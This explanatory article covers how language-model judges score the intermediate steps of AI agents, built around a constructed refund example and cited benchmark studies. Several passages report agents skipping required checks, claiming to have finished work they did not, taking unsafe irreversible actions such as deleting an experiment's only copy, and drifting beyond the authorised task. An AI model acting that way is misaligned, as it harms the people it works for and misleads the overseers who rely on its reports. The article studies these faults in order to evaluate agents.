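# Scoring the Intermediate Steps of an AI System's Work with a Language-Model Judge

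## What it means to score steps, with an example

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade another AI system's output. Developers use these judges when automatic checks are too crude and human graders are too slow or expensive. Most judges grade a finished product, such as an essay, a summary or the last message of a chat. A step judge grades the intermediate work, such as each inference in a mathematical argument or each action an agent takes. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a payment service.

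The *trajectory* is the full record of a run: the task, each step, whatever the environment returned, and the final answer. A *step* is one unit of the trajectory that gets its own score, and the *outcome* is whether the run ended in the right result. For an agent, the natural step is one tool call with its result. Written reasoning has no such clear boundaries, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe several ways of dividing it, from splitting at line breaks to having another model choose the boundaries. They warn that simple rules can produce steps of inconsistent size.

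### A refund with a missing check

Take a case constructed for illustration. A shop's support desk has a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the return policy, run an eligibility check on the order, refund the authorised amount, and reply. A customer wants to return an item, and the support agent does this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
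| 1 | Verifies the customer | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | Looks up the order | One item, $120 |
| 3 | Reads the return policy | 10% restocking fee |
| 4 | Refunds $108 | Refund completed |
| 5 | Replies politely and states the amount | (end of run) |

The amount is correct, since $120 less 10% is $108. If the order did qualify, the outcome is also right. But the agent never ran the eligibility check, so it paid out money without knowing whether the shop owed it. If the order had been outside the return window, skipping the check would have cost the shop $108.

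*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents the closest published example to this case, a simulated support desk built for testing judges. Its payment tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked that the order is eligible, as a real payment service would. In the $108 case only the procedure is wrong, but in Mohammadi's version of the fault the refund amount is also wrong when a restocking fee applies, because the full order total is paid back.

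The fault is also an omission, which makes it awkward to score. The missing check has no row in the table, so the grader has to mark the refund, which depended on that check, as the faulty step. A grader who looked only at whether each call was well formed would pass all five.

### From a rubric to a verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the whole procedure in one line: the evaluation is what the model generates from the material under review combined with a context, usually a prompt template. The result can be a score on a scale, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates, or a pick from several options. For steps it helps to split the input further:

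s = J(criterion, step, view)

Here J is the judge together with its prompt. The *criterion* is one question from the *rubric*, the written criteria and rating levels the judge uses to grade. The *view* is the part of the trajectory, and any other information, that the designer gives the judge for this verdict. The verdict is s, and it normally comes with a stated reason. The model generates that reason too, and Mohammadi notes that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The same inputs can produce different verdicts because a language model usually samples its output, so J is not a function in the mathematical sense. Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt can also change the verdict.

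The designer of a step judge chooses what to ask, what to show, and which verdicts share a call.

The question given to the judge matters because the same step can pass on one criterion and fail on another. In step 4, the amount follows from the order and the policy, but the agent had not confirmed eligibility before it paid. A vague question such as "is this a good step?" leaves the judge to choose which criterion to apply.

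The judge can assess a step only if it is shown the relevant information. If it sees only the customer's request and the final reply, it can only guess whether the eligibility check was done. Adding the *prefix*, everything in the trajectory before the step, lets the judge see that no check took place. It also needs the desk's written procedure to determine that the check was compulsory. But showing more can also do harm, because a judge that is shown the friendly reply and the correct balance may be open to outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out.

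The formula describes one verdict at a time, but a designer can also request several in one call, such as both questions about step 4 or one question about all five steps. This saves money because the judge reads the trajectory only once. However, the judge then produces each verdict with the earlier ones in its context, which can cause a halo effect, where a good impression on one point makes the judgement of another more favorable.

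In practice, choosing a judging format often settles more than one of these decisions. Lee and Hockenmaier list the usual formats for judging reasoning: the judge rules on the entire trace, finds the first wrong step in it, or rules on a single step given the question and the steps before it. A designer who asks the judge to find the first wrong step has also decided to show it the steps that come after the one it is judging.

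### Why the result is not enough

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term corrupt success for runs like the refund, where the agent reaches the right end state by a wrong procedure. A false success is a different problem, in which the agent claims to have finished a task it did not finish.

Corrupt success seems to be common, though the published rates depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and had GPT-5 examine the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs contained a violation. The definition is broad enough that a misreported price or an unanswered customer question disqualifies a run. The share also depends on how strictly GPT-5 graded.

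Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extracted rules from the agents' own instructions and checked runs from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Many of the breaches were minor. The model's most frequent one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and another was telling a customer that her itinerary now made more sense. The 83% figure is therefore hard to interpret without sorting the rules by importance. The same data also contain seven instances, very similar to the refund case, in which another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without the required identity check.

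Some hidden faults do lasting damage. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. That is a small number for so many runs, but an outcome score would not have distinguished a solved run that contained an unsafe action from a harmless one.

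A model can also reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning when it uses no tools. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

Failed runs can also contain good steps, but this mismatch is easier to overstate. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 tool-using runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In failed runs, the share of correct steps was 64.3% on a set of multi-turn tool-calling tasks, 47.3% on τ²-Bench, and only about 26% on two sets of research and question-answering tasks. Correct steps were therefore a majority on only one of the four sets. Successful runs contained between 3.8% and 14% incorrect steps.

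Part of the low share of correct steps in failed runs comes from a labelling rule. Once an agent had made an error, the annotators also marked every later step that depended on it as incorrect, until the agent corrected itself or moved on to something unrelated. Rahman and colleagues instead labelled each step on its own merits, and the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained an early mistake.

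The two labelling schemes would score the refund differently. Fan and colleagues list violating a policy among the marks of an incorrect step, so step 4 fails, and so does step 5, which reports the refund. The run scores three out of five. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it is a state-changing decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and that leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. Paying the correct $108 doesn't do that, so on a strict reading the run scores five out of five, and only a separate safety audit could flag the skipped check. Neither scheme is mistaken, but a designer who hasn't decided whether to track rule-following or the errors that derail a run will get step scores that nobody can interpret.

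### From mathematics to agents

Grading steps is older than today's agents and was applied early on to school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on whether the final answer was right (outcome-based feedback) with models trained on the reasoning itself (process-based feedback). Both gave about the same number of wrong final answers. But among solutions with correct final answers, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when models were trained on final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition problems and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step for correctness.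 When used to choose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than a reward model trained on outcomes.

These scorers were trained rather than prompted, but they fit the same formula. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the score of step t as PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), where q is the question and the x's are the steps. The view is the question plus the steps before t. The criterion does not appear because the training labels have fixed it. A prompted judge's criterion is written in plain text, so it is easy to change and also easy to get wrong.

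By 2026 researchers had extended step scoring to agents, which proved harder. Unlike a line of algebra, a single action is often not clearly right or wrong, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, and some methods estimate its correctness from how the run ends. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants some files copied into a backup folder. The agent issues a copy command that matches this intent, but the tool accepts only names in the current directory and the agent has not changed directory first. A judge that looked only for a sensible intention would approve the step. Agents also have to explore, so Fan and colleagues gave their annotators a neutral label for reasonable steps that lead nowhere, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending an email or, in many cases, issuing a refund.

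### How to read the numbers

Experiments on judges report their results in a handful of statistics. All the small examples below are constructed unless they name a source.

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of the same 100 steps and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Two graders who passed 90% of steps at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but their kappa was 0.767 because their labels were less lopsided. Kappa also depends on how fine the distinctions are. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models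 sort agents' mistakes into ten broad families, kappa was 0.66, but it dropped to 0.30 when the models had to agree on the exact category.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in line). If a human gives five runs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same runs 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the judge added three points to every score, so a judge can correlate highly with a human even if it scores far too high.

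AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a score separates faulty items from sound ones without requiring a pass mark. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two faulty runs score 3 and 6 and two sound runs score 5 and 8, with lower scores being worse. The faulty run scores lower in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Sharma and colleagues report an AUC of 0.680 for one of their rule-following scores as a predictor of whether a run had failed its task, which means the score gives some information about the outcome but not enough to substitute for it.

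A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are plausible given the data, and it matters most when a result looks perfect. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, yet the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%, because a judge with a true rate of 3.6% would still raise none in 100 clean runs about one time in forty.

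## Writing a rubric for each step

A designer has to divide the run into steps before writing any criteria. The support agent's tool calls already mark the boundaries, but agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard are harder to divide, because a single turn can hold several clicks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores such agents as they work toward a goal, treats each turn as a step. But some agents do more in a turn than others. Kimi K3 averaged 42 steps per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 76, possibly because Kimi K3 packed more actions into each step. The percentage of good steps is therefore hard to compare between agents that do different amounts of work in each step.

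The division into steps works if most steps serve one purpose. In OSWorld-Pro, 98.3% of steps worked towards a single sub-goal. If many steps serve two or three purposes, one verdict will cover several pieces of work, and the designer should make the steps smaller.

### Sub-goals come from the task

A sub-goal is a state that the agent has to reach on the way to completing the task, however it gets there. The support desk's written procedure yields six of them:

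- The desk has confirmed who the customer is.
- The record shows the order and its price.
- The record shows the policy terms that apply.
- The desk has confirmed that the order qualifies for a refund.
- The customer has received the authorised amount, once.
- The customer knows the result and the amount.

None of these states specifies a tool. If the order lookup included an eligibility flag, or a supervisor had already approved the return in writing, the agent would reach the fourth state without running a separate check.

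If the list of requirements is copied from a strong model's single successful run instead of written for each step, that run's incidental choices become requirements. For example, if the model found the order by email address, an agent that searched by order number would look wrong.

*ToolPRMBench* faced this problem in the part of the benchmark where a model received the opening of a reference solution and chose the next action. It treated any action that differed in substance from the reference as a candidate error, while acknowledging that the reference may not be the only valid solution. To catch wrongly labelled cases, it had three language models vote on whether the reference action was better, and people agreed with the result on 96 of 100 sampled items. The benchmark also uses milestones, which are close to sub-goals, but only for labelling. A model reads the milestones or the reference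 solution to locate the first wrong action in a failed run. The finished test items are pairs of a right and a wrong action, so they contain no criteria to reuse in a rubric.

Wang and colleagues started from the task instead. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the overall goal and the applications involved, and told it to produce sub-goals that each had one objective, needed one application and could be judged only yes or no. People then corrected the list so that every sub-goal served the overall goal, none overlapped, and together they covered all of it. In one example, the task is to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. This gives four sub-goals, none of which mentions a menu or a keyboard shortcut.

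They also discarded any task whose sub-goals did not depend on one another in sequence. This makes the benchmark harder, but many real tasks have a looser sequence. A support agent can read the return policy before or after looking up the customer's order, but confirming eligibility after the payment is useless. A rubric should require steps to happen in a particular sequence only when the sequence affects the result.

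### One question, with its evidence

"The reasoning is clear and professional" is a bad criterion for the refund step. It combines two questions, neither related to a sub-goal. No fact in the record would settle either question, and a polite agent would probably pass.

A good criterion is "The desk had confirmed eligibility before money moved." It concerns one state, and anyone can check it by looking for an eligibility result above the refund call. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says two experts judging a whole task independently should reach the same verdict. That test works just as well for a single step. Two support managers should agree on whether an eligibility result is there, though they could easily disagree about whether the reasoning was professional.

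Each criterion should also name the evidence that would settle it. For eligibility, the evidence is the written procedure and the results of the calls the agent made before the refund. With the evidence named, the designer knows what to show the judge, and the judge is kept from accepting the agent's own claim to have checked. Anthropic draws the same distinction between what an agent says and what it did in its example of a travel agent that announces a booked flight, which is judged by whether the reservation exists in the database.

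The rating levels need to be as specific as the criterion. Labels such as "good", "adequate" and "poor" leave the scale vague even when the criterion is precise. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had judges rate whole runs from 0 to 3 on general qualities such as the quality of the agent's plan. When a judge missed the human score by one point, it was usually because the judge had trouble choosing between the two middle scores, so the researchers also reported results with those two merged. A scale should have only as many levels as the designer can tell apart by different facts, which for most step criteria is two.

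The judge can also give two answers that are not ratings. "Not applicable" means that the question does not arise, for instance because the procedure waives the eligibility check for faulty goods. "Cannot tell" means that the material shown to the judge lacks the evidence. Anthropic recommends an answer of this sort so that a judge without enough information does not have to invent a verdict. But if the judge has the complete record and it contains no eligibility result, the answer is "fail". Without that rule, a cautious judge could answer "cannot tell" to every omission, and the refund rubric has to catch missing checks.

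### The rubric for the refund

This constructed rubric applies to any step in which the support agent issues a refund.

| Criterion | Evidence | Pass | Fail | Not applicable | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desk had confirmed the customer's identity before the refund | Results of earlier calls | An identity check succeeded for the holder of this order | The complete record has no such result | Never | Earlier calls are missing from the view |
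| The desk had confirmed eligibility before money moved | Results of earlier calls; written procedure | A result states that this order qualifies | The complete record has no such result, or a result states that the order does not qualify | The procedure exempts this order | Earlier calls or the procedure are missing |
| The refund is for the order that the customer wants to return | Customer's request; refund call | The order numbers match | The order numbers differ | Never | The request does not identify the order |
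| The amount is the authorised one | Order total; return policy; refund call | The amount equals the total less every deduction in the policy | Any other amount | Never | The total or the policy is missing |
| The payment went through | Result of the refund call | The payment tool reports a completed refund | The payment tool reports an error | Never | The result is missing |

Step 4 of the example passes every criterion except eligibility. It would fail eligibility even if the order later turned out to qualify, because the criterion concerns what the desk had confirmed when it paid. In Mohammadi's version of the fault, where the agent refunds the full total despite a restocking fee, the step would also fail on the amount, and a developer could see two separate faults.

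The table puts all the preconditions of a payment on the payment step, so that a skipped check still affects the score. Other steps need different and usually shorter rubrics. For a lookup, it may be enough to ask whether the agent queried the right record and whether the result served a sub-goal. The reply needs a criterion on whether it states the amount truthfully. The method for computing the total score, rather than the wording of a criterion, should determine whether one failure also counts against the steps that follow from it.

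### Steps that lead nowhere

Suppose that before reading the policy, the agent searches the customer's earlier orders to see whether the item was a replacement, and finds nothing. The search was reasonable and harmless, but it didn't advance any sub-goal. If the judge can only score steps on whether they made progress, the search gets the same score as a refund to the wrong person.

This becomes a practical problem once a developer uses the scores to choose between agents or to train them. An agent could then raise its score by looking things up less often, and the refund run went wrong because the agent skipped a check. A neutral level like the one that Fan and colleagues used avoids this, and a step rubric can define it by facts, in the same way as the other levels:

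- **Advances:** after the step, the record contains a state or fact that a sub-goal needs and that it did not contain before.
- **Neutral:** the step changed nothing outside the conversation and had a plausible use given what the agent knew, but produced nothing that a sub-goal needs.
- **Sets back:** the step undid a sub-goal, changed something without authority, or repeated a call whose answer the agent already had and had no reason to doubt.

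The condition about plausible use guards against abuse of the neutral level. A lenient judge could rate every doubtful step neutral, and an agent could pad its run with harmless lookups. Counting the steps separately would expose the padding.

The rubric also has to distinguish "neutral" from the two non-ratings. The search through old orders is neutral because the judge can see that it was reasonable and found nothing. If the judge couldn't see the result of the search, the right answer would be "cannot tell".

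### Four questions for every step

OSWorld-Pro is a large published test of sub-goal scoring. It covers 305 computer tasks with 2,814 sub-goals, on systems ranging from ordinary office software to unusual versions of Linux. For every step, annotators answered four questions in a fixed order:

1. **Targeted:** which sub-goal, if any, is the agent working towards?
2. **Feasible:** could the agent still complete that sub-goal in this environment, or does something like a software bug or a missing file block it?
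3. **Progressed:** did the step bring the sub-goal observably closer? An attempt is not enough.
4. **Completed:** did this step fully achieve the sub-goal for the first time?

If the judge answers "no" to the feasibility question, it must also answer "no" to the next two. In the presentation example, clicking the New Slide button targets the second sub-goal. The click counts as progress if it helps to create the slide, and as completion only if the required slide now exists.

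Labelling took more than 5,000 hours, with each annotator spending 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer also labelled every run before seeing the annotator's answers, which let the researchers measure how far two careful people agree. The researchers then had models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family judge the same runs, giving the model each whole run in a single call. The table gives the results for the largest model, Sol, and the smallest, Luna, each at its highest reasoning setting.

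| Question | Agreement between people (κ) | People (Macro-F1) | Sol (Macro-F1) | Luna (Macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progressed | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The F1 for "yes" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right and the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. People considered the targeted sub-goal feasible in 84.7% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, not far below Sol's 61.9.

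The judges could tell what the agent was trying to do and whether it had succeeded, but were much worse at telling whether success was possible and whether a step had helped. The completion figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because Wang and colleagues scored each question only on steps where the judge had answered the previous one correctly. But a simpler measure leads to a similar conclusion. In 94.1% of cases, Sol matched the human verdict on whether the agent ever completed a sub-goal, and the independent reviewers matched it in 95.6%.

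Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. An option may look unavailable until someone opens the right sub-menu, and a code change that adds both a feature and a bug could count as progress or not. This is plausible, since people also agreed less on these two questions, but they still agreed far more with each other than Sol did with them. Some of that gap may also come from missing definitions, which a rubric can supply. The annotators had written definitions, including a list of what can block a sub-goal and a rule that double-checking finished work is not progress. The judge prompt that the researchers published contains none of this. The judge has only to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether each sub-goal is feasible, being progressed towards and completed. It must also pick at least one sub-goal per step where possible, while annotators could pick none.

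Extra reasoning did not make up for them. Sol labeled 9.7% of sub-goals infeasible with reasoning switched off and only 5.1% at the highest setting, while the human figure was 15.3%. With more reasoning, its judgments of what the agent could still achieve became more optimistic.

The four questions reveal things that a final score would miss. Claude Opus 5 completed all the sub-goals in one run but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal. MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click, and only 39% of its clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages depend on Sol's judgments of which clicks made progress. Differences that large are probably real even if Sol is an unreliable judge, but smaller ones should carry little weight.

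OSWorld-Pro has no neutral level, so a step that verifies earlier work counts as "no progress" unless it turns up a problem or changes what the agent should do next. People marked 59.8% of steps as progress, and the remaining 40% include careful rechecking as well as missed clicks and blocked sub-goals. Treating rechecking this way is defensible for a benchmark that is partly about efficiency, but a designer who borrowed the scheme to measure the quality of each step would penalise caution. Whether a check counts as progress also depends on the list of sub-goals. In the refund task, the eligibility check would count because confirmed eligibility is a sub-goal, but looking at the order again before paying would not.

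### General dimensions instead of sub-goals

Writing sub-goals for every task is a lot of work, and Jia and colleagues avoid it. Their framework, Agent GPA (short for goal, plan, action), rates each run on the same general dimensions whatever the task:

- Goal fulfilment: did the result meet the user's goal?
- Plan quality: was the plan a good way to reach it?
- Plan adherence: did the agent follow its plan?
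- Logical consistency: does each action fit what came before and the agent's instructions?
- Execution efficiency: did the agent avoid wasted work?

Two more judges look at which tools the agent chose and how it called them. Each judge scores the run as a whole and refers to individual steps only in its explanation, where it cites the problems it found.

Experts had annotated 281 errors in 59 test runs. Together, these judges identified 95% of the errors and located 86%, while a single general-purpose judge from an earlier benchmark identified 55% and located 49%. The improvement is large but has several possible causes, since there were more of the new judges and their prompts included examples from the same set of runs.

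The dimensions also overlap. The published figures imply that the plan-adherence judge caught 111 of the 281 errors, and that annotators had assigned only 57 of those to plan adherence. The overlap does no harm if the aim is just to find errors, but it makes the separate scores hard to interpret, because a low mark for plan adherence may reflect a badly formed tool call.

In the refund example, the score would depend on the dimension. If the agent's own plan never included an eligibility check, the agent would score perfectly on following its plan, but it might lose points on logical consistency, which covers obedience to instructions. General dimensions make sense when tasks vary too much for anyone to write sub-goals in advance, but a support desk with a written procedure already has them.

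### How format and wording shift the score

A rubric with the right criteria can still produce different scores depending on its layout. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5, then changed details of the prompt that should not matter, such as listing the levels from 5 down to 1 or replacing the numbers with letters. On a benchmark of 2,780 answers, reversing the order changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Using letters changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores and 30.5% of Qwen3-8B's.

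These rates probably overstate the format's effect somewhat. The researchers made the models' output as repeatable as they could but report no second run of the unchanged prompt, so some scores might have changed even with the same prompt. The judges are also old models by now. The changes were mostly small. When GPT-4o's score changed after the reversal, it moved by about 1.2 points on average, and its correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584.

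Li and colleagues recommend unconventional rubric formats, such as descending order or letter grades. The evidence is weak, because formats that helped one judge often hurt another. Roman numerals, for example, mostly helped GPT-4o but mostly hurt the Qwen models. It seems safer to choose one format, test it on the judge that will use it, and keep it throughout the project. If a team reverses the order of its rubric halfway through, scores may change even though the agent has not.

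Reference answers had a stronger effect. When the prompt included a sample answer scored between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give the answer under review a similar score. A sample with full marks did not have this effect and gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. Adding a full-marks sample also changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores. This suggests that any worked example in a step rubric should show a step that passes every criterion.

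The wording of a criterion can also predict the judge's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the rubric text alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't by itself show that the judge is flawed, because some criteria are hard to satisfy and a classifier can learn which ones most answers fail.

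In more worrying follow-up experiments, they wrote pairs of answers, one meeting a criterion and one violating it, and the judge changed its verdict in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. In the first set, the judge failed the answer on both the criterion and its opposite 82.4% of the time. These results all come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and some of the constructed pairs may have been ambiguous, so the rates do not carry over to current judges. A designer can still use the same test by inserting an eligibility result above the refund call and running the judge again. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge is not using the evidence.

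### Small judges and good rubrics

If the rubric largely determines the grade, a cheap judge may be enough. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three reasoning settings, wrote answers and then graded all of them against a rubric. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Larger models, including Claude Opus 5, gave practically the same grades.

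Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and rating levels, but keeping the official answer where one existed, changed almost nothing. Agreement between judges was 0.880 before and 0.888 after, on a coefficient where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and judges with more reasoning effort began to do better. Scoring suffered most on questions the judges could not solve themselves. On a mathematics question that they could solve, they still told good answers from bad.

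The correct answer, then, was the main thing that carried over from the full rubric. For an agent's step, the closest equivalent is the facts that settle each criterion, such as the authorised amount of $108 and the text of the procedure. Without these facts, a judge has to redo part of the task instead of just comparing the step against them. This analogy is untested because Lin graded exam answers, not agent steps. The study also had no human marker, so it shows that cheap and expensive judges agree, but not that they are right.

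The OSWorld-Pro results fit this reading. Luna came within one point of Sol on what a step targeted and whether it completed the sub-goal, which a judge can usually tell from the screen. It was 22 points behind on progress, where the prompt gave the judge nothing to compare the step with. Judging the whole set cost about $15 with Luna and $250 with Sol, so a designer could reasonably use Luna for criteria with a factual answer and Sol for the rest.

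### Routes that the designer did not foresee

Step rubrics can penalize agents for solving a task in an unexpected way. In its guide, Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. The company has found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and it says grading the result is often better than grading the path. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

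Sub-goals answer much of this objection because they constrain the states the agent reaches and leave the route open. The refund rubric does not require a particular eligibility tool, so a flag in the order record or a supervisor's written approval would do. Anthropic's sample refund test, offered as an illustration of the available checks, is stricter in one respect. It requires the agent to make three tool calls, in any order, for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. Still, it is hard to imagine a support desk accepting a refund without an identity check, whatever route the agent took.

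However, sub-goals can still prescribe a route. "The agent has read the return policy" looks like a state, but it would fail an agent that already had the policy in its instructions. Changing it to "The record shows the policy terms that apply" avoids this problem. The order of the sub-goals can also prescribe a route. The judge prompt in OSWorld-Pro allows a step to target only the sub-goals of the previous step or the one that comes next. If an agent notices late in the task that an early sub-goal went wrong and returns to repair it, the judge cannot properly label the repair.

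Some routes are invalid even if they reach the right result, such as when an agent skips the eligibility check and guesses correctly. An alternative route should count as valid if the people responsible for the procedure would accept it. With the airline loophole, the customer and the airline might well disagree about that, and a rubric can't settle the disagreement. But a team can read the failed runs, as Anthropic advises, and add to the list of accepted evidence whenever a valid route was scored as a failure.

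### When code should do the checking

Several criteria in the refund rubric don't need a language model. A short program can compare order numbers, subtract a restocking fee and look for an identity check. Anthropic recommends code wherever it is possible and a model where it is necessary, since code is faster and cheaper and gives the same answer every time. If the eligibility tool returns a structured result, that criterion can be code as well. For a refund call r:

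pass(r) = there is a result e before r such that order(e) = order(r) and eligible(e) = true

This does check an order of events, but it is a single constraint between two of them. Everything else about the run can vary.

Code-based checks fail when valid evidence comes in a form the programmer did not expect. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of web agents in which fixed rules underestimated success by rejecting valid runs, while language-model judges tended to overestimate it. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the team fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

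For the refund, code can reasonably check identity, order number, amount and payment status, and search for a structured eligibility result. If the code finds none, the judge can look for other evidence, such as a supervisor's note in plain language. The judge also has to decide whether the final reply explains the deduction clearly enough for the customer to follow. Where a criterion needs both arithmetic and interpretation, code can calculate the amount first and put it in the judge's prompt as the correct answer.

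## How much of the earlier trajectory the judge needs

One simple rule for a step judge is to show it the step and leave out the rest of the conversation. There are good reasons for the rule, but a judge that followed it strictly would pass the $108 refund. A designer has at least five views to choose from:

| View | What the judge sees when it scores the refund | Can it notice the missing eligibility check? |
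|---|---|---|
| Step alone | The refund call and its result | No |
| Step with its premises | Also the order total and the restocking fee | Only if someone has listed eligibility as a precondition |
| Short window | Also the last step or two | Not reliably, since a check could lie further back |
| Whole prefix | Everything before the refund | Yes, if it also has the written procedure |
| Whole trajectory | Everything, including the final reply | Yes, on the same condition, but it also sees how the run ended |

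Showing the judge less of the earlier trajectory should reduce distraction, because a long record contains a lot of text irrelevant to the step. It should also limit the halo effect, since a judge that never reads the agent's courteous opening messages can't be swayed by them. And it can take less compute. If every step adds about the same amount of text, judging each of n steps against its whole prefix means reading n(n+1)/2 steps' worth of text, because the judge rereads the start of the run every time. For a run of 50 steps, that is 1,275 steps' worth, compared with 50 for a single reading of the whole run.

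The refund example is a reason to show the judge more of the trajectory. Nothing in step 4 reveals the skipped check, so the judge can only establish that it is missing by seeing all the earlier steps, or a complete list of them. Other faults also spread over many steps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that use the right tools with plausible arguments at every step while the run as a whole drifts beyond the task the user authorised.

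A short window is an awkward compromise because it can leave out steps the judge needs. If the judge were given only the two steps before the refund, it would have to answer "cannot tell" about the identity check, which took place in step 1. It also couldn't rule out an earlier eligibility check. A window of three steps would be enough for this run, but not for one in which the agent had made a few more lookups.

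### Steps judged against their premises

Showing the judge only a few earlier steps suits mathematics best, because each step of a solution usually depends on only a few earlier ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls these the step's premises. Together the premises must be enough to verify the step, and removing any one of them must make it unverifiable.

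The refund calculation can serve as a constructed example:

1. The order cost $120.
2. The restocking fee is 10% of $120, which is $12.
3. Delivery was free.
4. The refund is $120 − $12 = $108.

The premises of line 4 are lines 1 and 2. A judge checking line 4 doesn't need to know about delivery.

The method works in four stages:

1. **Find the premises.** A model reads the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and lists the earlier steps that the next one relies on.
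2. **Check the mathematics.** The judge looks for a miscalculation in the step alone, without the rest of the solution.
3. **Check the logic.** The judge decides whether the step is consistent with its premises, and sees no other earlier steps.
4. **Trace the consequences.** An algorithm follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but at least one of its premises is wrong, the algorithm labels it an *accumulation error*.

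Suppose line 2 of the example gave the fee as $15 and line 4 then concluded that the refund was $105. The subtraction in line 4 is correct but uses the wrong fee from line 2, so line 4 is an accumulation error.

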